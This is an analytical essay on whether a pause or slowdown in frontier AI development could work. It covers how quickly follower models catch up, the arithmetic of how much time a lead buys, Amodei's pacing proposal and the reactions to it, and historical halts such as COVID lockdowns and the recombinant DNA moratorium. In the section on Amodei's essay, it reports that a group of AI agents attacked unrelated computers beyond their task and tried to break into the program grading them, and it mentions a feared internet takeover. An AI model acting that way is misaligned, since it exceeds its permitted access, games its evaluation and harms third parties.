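Ideas spread through papers, gossip and people who change jobs. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because rivals can then focus on the right problem. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months despite limited public information. Several developers likewise built reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one.

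A company that has learned an idea still has to make it work. The final training run may take three months, and the experiments before it can cost more than the run. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training, which they probably wouldn't do if they could copy a finished training method. Leading companies also learn from smaller rivals by reading their papers and hiring their staff.

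Leading AI companies now publish less about how they build their models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They thought advances in these areas were by then spreading mainly through employees who switched companies.

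Relatively few researchers of Chinese origin in the United States move back to China. Of 100 who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Chinese companies pay far less and have less compute to try new ideas. Qian concludes that a brain drain would be too small to affect the frontier during any likely slowdown. This seems right for the overall number of researchers, but it may understate how much useful knowledge a few of them can bring. An engineer who knows which of ten approaches worked can save a new employer nine failed experiments. One returnee, Yang Zhilin, runs Moonshot.

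Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model at once, as publishing them would, and the thief could take models that the developer never released. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A thief needs chips to run the model but avoids the expense of training it, so one theft could almost eliminate the thief's lag behind the leading developer.

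### Falling training costs

Waiting also works, because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a common test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues describe the process with two functions:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

Here i is the money invested in training, b is the compute it buys, and p is the performance of the resulting model. Together they give p = f_a(f_h(i)). Cheaper chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, so the same investment buys better performance each year. This has two effects:

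- The **access effect** is that reaching a given performance takes less money, so more developers can reach it.
- The **performance effect** is that a given budget reaches higher performance, and this applies to the richest developers too.

If the compute needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds each year and chip prices stay the same, a capability that costs $1 billion today will cost about $111 million in two years and $12 million in four. Many more firms will then be able to afford it. But after two years, a leader who still spends $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $9 billion at the start. If all developers benefit equally from the improvements, one with a tenth of the leader's budget will stay about 2.1 years behind, because that is how long the cost of a given capability takes to fall tenfold.

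A threefold annual reduction is close to the measured rate. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given language-model performance halves every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold reduction per year. The uncertainty is large, with halving times from 5.3 to 13 months, or annual reductions from 4.8-fold to 1.9-fold. Chips have also become cheaper, with performance per dollar doubling about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If both trends hold, the total cost falls about 3.8-fold a year, and the $1 billion capability would cost about $69 million after two years and $5 million after four. These measurements predate the heavy use of AI in AI research, so the current rate may well be higher.

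The model implies that the biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Others reach them later, as costs fall, which gives the leaders and their governments some time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues expected the lead to grow if the leaders kept raising their spending. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

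This rule has exceptions. Some specialised models need little compute. An early version of AlphaFold was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, and similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon. Developers can also overlook a dangerous ability that users discover later. And followers catch up when better performance is no longer useful, as happened long ago with recognising handwritten digits.

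Reductions in the compute needed to train a model can't fully explain how quickly followers have caught up. According to data from Epoch AI (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. If the compute needed falls 2.7-fold a year, an elevenfold reduction should take about two and a half years. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as high on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and K2.5's benchmark score may exaggerate its capability. But the gap between the expected and actual times is large enough to suggest that distillation, copied ideas or unusually efficient engineering also helped.

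### How far behind the followers are

The lag is how long only the leaders have a capability, so it affects how much time a pause could gain. Several groups have tried to measure it. Epoch AI describes its method in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) and uses the same index to compare Chinese and US models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The most recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

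| Source | What it compared with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models, general index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
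| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models, length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model | 177 days |

Some of the variation comes from how each source defines "behind". For each day in its period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, and it averages four months. But Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. It estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points would take about seven months. The four-month figure is probably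 lower partly because an open model counts as level if its score is lower by no more than the margin of error.

Raschka instead counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open model's score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grew only because 29 days had passed. A lag quoted for release day is therefore the smallest that a model will ever have, and an average over many days, such as Epoch AI's, will tend to be longer. Single releases also change the result a lot. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts DeepSeek V3 at 9.8 months behind in December 2024, while Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, released a month later, at 130 days.

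The choice of tests matters at least as much. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, included some that are not public, and estimated a lag of eight months. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they can see, so the longer lags probably better reflect how these models perform on unfamiliar work.

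Assessments of Kimi K3 vary widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) on Arena, a site that ranks AI models. Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release on a general index. A week after the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested K3's hacking ability and found it well behind (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the program, whereas the best models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a model that is well behind can be dangerous to a poorly defended network.

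Rankings based on users' votes can even place an older model above a newer one. In late November, Arena's general ranking had K3.1 Pro in 29th place and the older K3 in 22nd, though their scores were within the margin of error, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Gaps in points are also hard to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index found the top US and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many months of work it would take to close the gap. On another Artificial Analysis index, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* put K3.1 Pro 18 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, while EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Artificial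 Analysis had recently changed its method, which may explain the difference.

Six to eight months is probably a better working estimate than two or three for someone worried about misuse, because it is based more on private tests and hacking tasks. But all these figures compare public releases, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK institute measured a lag in hacking of 4 to 7 months for leading open models in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. More recently, Tom's Hardware reported that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and US developers have made distillation harder. If it does grow, the effects of the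 two measures will be hard to separate, since both began at about the same time.

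## The argument that a pause fails once AI has spread

If open-weight developers and Chinese companies can match a frontier model within about half a year, a pause by the leading US companies looks almost pointless. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall the models that people have already downloaded.
2. Followers are only months behind the leaders.
3. A pause binds only those who accept it, and some rivals won't.
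4. The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so more developers can reach it each year.

The conclusion is that a pause buys little time and may hand the lead to developers who take less care.

Researchers have at least rough answers to the empirical questions of whether anyone can recall a model, how long the lag is and how fast costs fall. The claim that some rivals would refuse to pause is a prediction about politics. The fear about careless developers is also a political prediction, and it assumes that those who refuse would be the least careful.

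### Who makes the argument

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made much of this case in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. She expected any pause that governments would realistically adopt to leave out important countries, and thought it would push research towards places with looser rules. Progress there would limit how long the pause could last, and the pausing countries would probably resume in a hurry. She also worried that developers would gain a large amount of computing power at once when a pause on training ended. If chip performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years. Belrose also thought safety researchers would learn little during a pause because they would have only models like GPT-4 to study. That argument is out of date, since they now have far more capable models.

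In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, argues that even the most careful proposal, a conditional slowdown among the few developers at the frontier, depends on trust. Each government would have to give up an advantage now without being able to confirm that its rival had done the same. Amir also points out that within a year of the United States tightening its chip controls, the Chinese chip maker SMIC was producing chips that the controls were meant to block. This is good evidence that the controls don't block everything, but they may still slow developers down. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks Chinese developers still lack advanced chips and memory more than anything else.

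The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* puts more weight on what has already spread. Chinese hackers have used an automated hacking system built on an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites, so the essay says people who want a pause are "already too late". It also dismisses an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because, by its count, four more countries have acquired the bomb since the treaty took effect. But four countries in more than half a century is fairly slow. The Free Beacon credits American promises to defend allies rather than the treaty. That may be right, but it would still mean that governments slowed the spread of a technology whose basic principles were widely known.

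President Trump gave the shortest version of the argument on 13 September 2026, when he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that there could be guardrails but gave no details. A day later he called the fears about AI "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). His argument depends less on how far AI has spread than on the value of being first. If the winner gets everything, even a short pause is very risky.

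Some people who want to slow AI development also accept part of this argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company would "change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing.

### How much time a lead buys

A little arithmetic shows which of these claims matter most. Let L be the leaders' lead, counted in months of progress at their normal pace. Let s be the leaders' speed and r the followers' speed, where 1 is the leaders' normal pace. After t months the lead has changed from L to L − (r − s)t, so followers draw level after

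L / (r − s) months.

In a full pause, s is 0 and this becomes L/r. If s is at least as large as r, the followers never catch up.

Suppose L is 8, which is about what the US government's testers estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Leaders' speed (s) | Followers at full pace (r = 1) | Followers at half pace (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pause) | 8 months | 16 months |
| 0.25 | About 11 months | 32 months |
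| 0.5 | 16 months | Never; the lead stays at 8 months |
| 0.75 | 32 months | Never; the lead grows |

These times overstate what leaders gain by slowing down instead of stopping, because leaders who merely slow down are still advancing. If they return to full speed once the followers draw level, they will have delayed the frontier by

L(1 − s) / (r − s) months.

When r is 1, the delay always equals L. Running at half speed for 16 months delays the frontier by eight months, the same as stopping for eight months. When r is 0.5, a full stop delays the frontier by 16 months and running at quarter speed delays it by 24. At half speed, the delay grows for as long as the leaders maintain that speed. So if followers are slower than the leaders, and the leaders refuse to fall behind, a long slowdown delays the frontier more than a short pause.

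This gives some support to the policy writer Anton Leicht, although his reasoning is different. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position. He is more favourable to pacing, because governments could choose the speed as they went, but says nobody has yet settled what pacing would mean in practice.

### Whether followers would keep up their pace

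In normal times r is close to 1, since the lag has been roughly steady for years, but it could fall once the leaders stop. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put the raw US lead over China at four to eight months. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Dividing the lead by that catch-up time gives an r between 0.33 and 0.67.

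The estimate of a year is a judgement rather than a measurement, but a plausible mechanism supports it. Followers could keep distilling the leaders' existing models during a pause, so they would not slow down immediately. They would slow as they approached the level of those models, because they would have less left to learn from them and no newer ones to distil. If they covered the first four months of an eight-month gap at full pace and the last four at half pace, they would need 4 + 4/0.5 = 12 months to catch up. After that they would have to advance without a stronger model to copy, so they might not pull ahead quickly.

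The fall in r would be larger if the closest follower were MiniMax rather than DeepSeek, because MiniMax has probably relied much more on distilling Claude. A leader could reduce r further by making distillation harder or by withdrawing its best model during the pause, though withdrawing the model would annoy its customers.

There are also reasons to expect r to rise. A government that saw its rival stop might provide more money and chips, and AI might take over more of the research. Rodriguez (2026) explains that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month, but a competitor with AI that could do all of its research might get through several months' worth in that time. With an r of 2, an eight-month lead lasts only four months. This worry seems most serious when rivals are nearly level and have plenty of chips. Automated researchers need compute, so a follower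 short of chips would gain less from them.

Falling training costs are a strong objection to a ten-year pause that relies on a fixed compute limit, but a weak one to a one-year pause. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.7-fold a year, it drops to about a seventh in two years, which lets in some new developers but probably not many. Over ten years it would drop by a factor of about 20,000, and a limit fixed at today's level would no longer keep anybody out. But part of the fall comes from research at the leading companies, and a pause that covered that research would slow the fall.

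### Models that nobody has built

Nobody can recall existing models, but much less follows from this than the Free Beacon suggests. A pause is aimed at stronger models that don't exist yet, and as Rodriguez points out, everyone could go on using the present ones. The attack on Taiwan is a reason to improve defences now, and a pause would do nothing about the model used in it. Whether hackers get a much better model next year depends on who can build one.

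Few companies can advance the frontier of AI. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a September post by Alberto in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, goes as far as saying that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress there and that others will struggle to catch up. That now looks a little too strong, after Google's run of new models in the autumn. Even so, the number of developers who would have to stop is small compared with the number of people who hold a capable model.

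Amir uses the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 to show how hard it is to halt AI. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension, and Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everybody. The company noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had caused the alarm. Stopping one company achieved little because others had equivalent models, but the government did stop Anthropic quickly. The example therefore supports measures that cover every frontier developer.

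The AI Futures Project also disputes that racing ahead protects a lead. US companies are far from secure against theft by a foreign state. If China can steal a model soon after a US company trains it, the lead in practice lasts only as long as the theft takes, and an extra eight months of research does little to lengthen it. Slowing capabilities while improving security as fast as possible could leave the United States further ahead when models become most dangerous. This seems right if security improves during the slowdown, but a pause in which companies simply waited would not have this benefit.

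### Amodei's essay and the limit set by the lead

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), is the best-known attempt to slow down without giving up the lead. He gave two reasons for concern. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

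He had not supported a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two spent on making models safe could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
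- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that pacing doesn't mean halting training. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI quickly supported him. But David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused him of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and told companies frightened of their own unreleased models to slow down without waiting for permission.

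In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that the plan is limited by the lead of US companies over China. If democracies slow down by more than that lead, he wrote, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. In the arithmetic above, this is the case where r is 1 and the total delay can never exceed L. If r is really about 0.5, Amodei's limit is too strict, because followers who depend on the leaders would slow down with them. He also wanted to keep the lead as large as possible by maintaining restrictions on chip sales to China and acting against smuggling and distillation. Those measures would increase L and reduce r.

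On 30 November, in a sequel proposing US legislation, Amodei repeated that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project responded the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026). He accepts that a lead limits what one country can do, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

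Much of this disagreement is about how useful a year is. Amodei thinks a year or two of safety research could make a great difference. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make a superintelligent AI safe. His colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated that limiting companies to using 15% of their compute to improve capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by about a year. They thought a year would most likely not be enough, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable. If they are right, a lead is useful mainly because it gives time to negotiate.

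An agreement changes L because it changes who the followers are. If one company stops alone, L is its lead over its nearest competitor, which may be a few weeks or nothing. This is why Anthropic expected so little from a pause by one company. If all US companies stop, L is their lead over China. If Chinese companies stop too, L is the lead over whoever comes next, which is probably much longer because most of the world's AI compute is in those two countries. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down domestically can gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

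The countries needn't stop completely. Associated Press' *The problem with slowing down AI* lists four levels of international agreement that Amodei described, from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; tests before release; a speed limit on AI that improves itself; and a broad slowdown or pause. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left both countries able to deter an attack. If both sides slow by the same proportion, each keeps its place, which suits the leader but requires the follower to agree to stay behind.

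### How large a lead is enough

Amodei's rule requires somebody to say how much of its lead a country can safely give up. When Qian visited Washington, several people said that tighter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. Qian asked how far ahead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies implied that a larger lead was always better.

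If r equals 1, a government that wants to keep a margin of M months can delay the frontier by L − M months. A lead of eight months and a margin of three would allow a delay of five. But if officials always want a margin at least as large as their lead, they can't delay at all, however successful the export controls are. Qian thinks this is roughly what happens. Evaluations have consistently found Chinese models behind, yet commentators keep describing China as catching up or about to win, so the advice to get ahead first can block regulation indefinitely.

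Qian attributes this to anxiety and finds that people support it with facts that have little to do with frontier AI. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry accounts for nearly two-thirds of China's consumption, and extra power can't make up for missing chips. People also say China's surveillance system gives it better data, but only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries begin training on largely the same, mostly Western, material.

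Anxiety may not be the whole explanation. Estimates of the lag range from about three months to more than eight and are mostly based on released models, and one efficient new method could shorten the lag. So a cautious official has good reason to want a margin. But Qian shows that hardly anyone will give a figure for that margin, and without one, no evidence about the lead could ever justify slowing down.

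It is also unclear what the United States would need to lead in. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter so little. He also asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants for the United States. If a large lead frightens the follower into a greater effort, r rises and the lead provides less time than it seems to.

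### China's response

China first responded officially on 14 September, when Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development together. The commerce ministry was harsher, describing the essay as further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", as quoted in Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

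In these remarks, neither ministry said whether China would slow down if the United States did. They objected to containment. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan cites, made this objection most clearly when he said that Amodei admits pacing will eventually require China's cooperation, yet asks for restrictions on chips and computing power meant to widen the American lead. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) notes that Chinese leaders have also warned about AI, though mainly about what foreign entities might do with it. The response is therefore fairly strong evidence that China would resist an agreement that kept it in second place, but only weak evidence that it would refuse every agreement.

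A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, helps to show what a refusal would depend on. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes its model of a race between a leader and a laggard. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the value of winning, the cost of losing control of AI, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. There are four possible results:

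- Both pause.
- Both race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other won't.
- The leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake.

Amodei's essay assumes the last of these and proposes to prevent it mainly with chip controls. In the model, though, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to expect a worse catastrophe, not when its chip supply falls. Trump's belief that whoever wins AI wins has the opposite effect, because a larger prize leaves less room for any agreement.

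This also weakens Amir's claim that a pause needs trust. He thinks some restraints would hold without it, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force, because an army that loses control of its weapons endangers itself first. A restraint on training dangerous models would also hold without trust if governments believed that developers could lose control of them. Few seem to believe this strongly enough yet to act on it alone. Evidence could change that, and a country can share evidence about accidents without giving up any of its lead. By the newspaper's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

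## Temporary halts: lockdowns, research moratoria and AI pauses

A halt of weeks or months can either reverse growth, so that the problem is smaller when the halt ends, or delay growth while people prepare something else. Lockdowns can reverse growth. If infections double every four days without restrictions and halve every eight days under lockdown, an eight-week lockdown halves them seven times, cutting them by a factor of 128. Infections then take another four weeks to double seven times and return to their original level, so the lockdown delays the epidemic by twelve weeks in total.

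A pause in training AI models can only delay growth, because existing copies don't die out. The delay is at most as long as the pause, and shorter if developers catch up quickly afterwards, so the value of a pause depends mostly on how people use the time.

### How much the lockdowns did

Testing in early 2020 was too patchy to show how many people had caught COVID-19. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) therefore inferred infections from deaths in 11 European countries up to 4 May. Their model allowed the reproduction number, R, to change only on dates when a government introduced a measure. On average R fell by 82%, from about 3.8 to 0.66, and ended below 1 in all 11 countries. They then ran the model again with R held at its starting value. This run produced 3.1 million more deaths, which they counted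 as deaths averted.

*The coronavirus response*, a critical account of pandemic modelling, reports that the Belgian state used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

In a commentary on *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) objected that R falls by itself as a virus runs out of people to infect. This is true but can't explain much of the fall in R, because the model estimated that at most 4% of the population had caught the virus by 4 May, which would lower R by about 4%. That estimate could be wrong, but a large antibody survey in Spain matched it closely.

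A bigger problem is that frightened people stay at home without being told to. The model let R change only when a government acted, so its estimates of the effect of government action included the effect of whatever people did voluntarily at about the same time. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that, for this reason, their comparison overstates how many people would have died without restrictions, although it also leaves out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused. Sweden, one of the 11 countries, got R below 1 without a general lockdown.

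Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, tried to estimate the effect of each measure separately. They used data from 41 countries between January and May 2020, and relied on differences in when and in what order governments had introduced the measures.

| Measure | Reduction in R | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% |
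| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Only high-risk businesses closed, such as bars and gyms | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of all the others | 13% | −5 to 31% |

The reductions multiply. The average country started with an R of 3.3, so limiting gatherings to 10 people, closing schools and universities, and closing only high-risk businesses would bring R to 3.3 × 0.58 × 0.62 × 0.82 = 0.97, just low enough for the outbreak to shrink. All the measures together cut R by 77%, to about 0.76, and the order to stay at home added the least, though it was the most drastic.

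The ranking seems fairly reliable. It broadly held up when Brauner and colleagues varied their data and assumptions in 206 ways. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections* applied a different model to the same data and found smaller effects in a very similar order. But neither analysis separates a measure's direct effect from the effect of the alarm it causes. Closing schools may have worked partly by convincing adults that the danger was serious.

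In *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, the economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion. They screened 19,646 studies and combined the results of 22, accepting only studies that compared how deaths changed in places with different rules. This excluded Flaxman's study, which they also criticised for assuming, in effect, that voluntary distancing did nothing. Eight of the 22 studies used an Oxford University index of how strict each government's rules were. Their weighted average implied that the lockdowns of spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2% compared with a policy of recommendations only, or by about 6,000 deaths in Europe and 4,000 in the United States by the end of June.

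The eight estimates behind the average range from 35% fewer deaths to 12% more, and the three studies with the smallest margins of error carry about three quarters of the weight. A small margin of error does not rule out bias, and the unweighted average is 8.9%. The weighted average was 0.2% in the first version, *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns* (2022), in which the economists concluded that governments should reject lockdowns as a policy instrument. Critics at ETH Zurich replied in *Comment on "A literature review and meta-analysis of the effects of lockdowns"* that the analysis lacked rigour and should not guide policy. The economists defended it in a 2023 reply.

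The findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Flaxman and colleagues compared restrictions with a world in which nobody changed their behaviour, while Herby and colleagues compared strict rules with official advice. Herby and colleagues also concede that some compulsory measures may have been necessary to make people take the danger seriously. Both groups could be roughly right if people cut most of their contacts voluntarily or after fairly mild rules. Data from later in the pandemic are unlikely to settle the disagreement. *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands* (Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that growing immunity, new variants and the seasons all make the effect of the rules harder to measure.

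Voluntary action would probably account for a much smaller share of an AI pause. People who stay at home in an epidemic protect themselves, but a developer that stops training gives up income and perhaps its lead. Even if advice did nearly as much as orders in 2020, that is little evidence that AI companies would follow advice.

### How New Zealand and China ended elimination

A few governments tried to eliminate the virus. New Zealand closed its border and ordered a strict lockdown in March 2020, and by June it had no known cases. For most of the next 14 months people lived almost normally behind the closed border. Then the more contagious Delta variant got in, and in October 2021 the government gave up on elimination. It kept restrictions on Auckland, the largest city, until December. By then about 90% of people aged 12 and over had received two vaccine doses, and the virus spread widely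 only afterwards.

China kept its controls for another year, then dropped most of them within days in December 2022, after widespread protests and with the Omicron variant already spreading despite them. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose. Within two months, most of the population had probably caught the virus. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks, and most outside estimates of the total are between one and two million.

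Without its halt, China would probably have had far more deaths in 2020, when there was no vaccine. But New Zealand used its time better and lifted its last major restrictions when people were ready for the virus, while China lifted its restrictions when it could no longer sustain them. An AI pause with a fixed end date, or one that ends when political support runs out, could also end before people are ready.

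Both countries also show that a national halt can work even if other countries don't join it, provided the border is closed. A government can quarantine travellers for two weeks, but keeping out a model that people can download would be much harder.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to join its members in putting off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had only recently learned to make it, and some worried about creating a dangerous microbe by accident. One kind of experiment gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other inserted DNA from animal viruses. The request was narrower than a temporary ban on all recombinant DNA experiments, which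 is how the research group AI Impacts describes it in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with rules. They ruled out a few experiments and allowed the rest, with stronger containment for riskier work. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned the rules into guidelines for all the research it funded. The halt had lasted about seven months, and the formal guidelines came nearly two years after it began. The NIH began to relax them a few years later, when the feared accidents had not happened. AI Impacts notes that the rules are still stricter than before 1974.

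Some work did move abroad, but because of the guidelines rather than the halt. In 1978 a Harvard team took its experiments with the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England because the guidelines required a level of containment it didn't have at home. Its rival Genentech, a new company, used DNA that chemists had built from scratch, which the strictest rules didn't cover. Genentech was first to produce human insulin.

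The voluntary halt worked under favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew each other, and a delay of several months did them little harm. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts this with AI, arguing that commercial rivals rarely hold back, though scientific ones may. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Genentech's shortcut around the guidelines supports the point, since the 1974 halt came before anybody had a product to sell.

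### Paying researchers not to make pathogens more dangerous

In October 2014, after a series of accidents in US federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a requirement that a panel weigh the risks and benefits of each such project before the government funded it.

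The halt applied only to people who took American government money, but this reached further than American law would have. A laboratory in Rotterdam had to stop some of its influenza work because the NIH was paying for it. There is little sign that the paused projects moved to other funders, perhaps because few others would pay for them. The definition of what the halt covered left a bigger gap, because the NIH decided that bat coronavirus experiments it was helping to fund in Wuhan fell outside it, so they continued.

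In May 2025, an executive order by President Trump began a second halt. It ended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in China and some other countries, and suspended it in the United States until officials had written a new policy. The policy was due within 120 days but took more than a year, appearing in the summer of 2026. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of such research who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomed it and says it forbids turning AI-assisted designs into real pathogens. He also asks what other countries will do, and a funding rule can't restrain laboratories that don't need American money.

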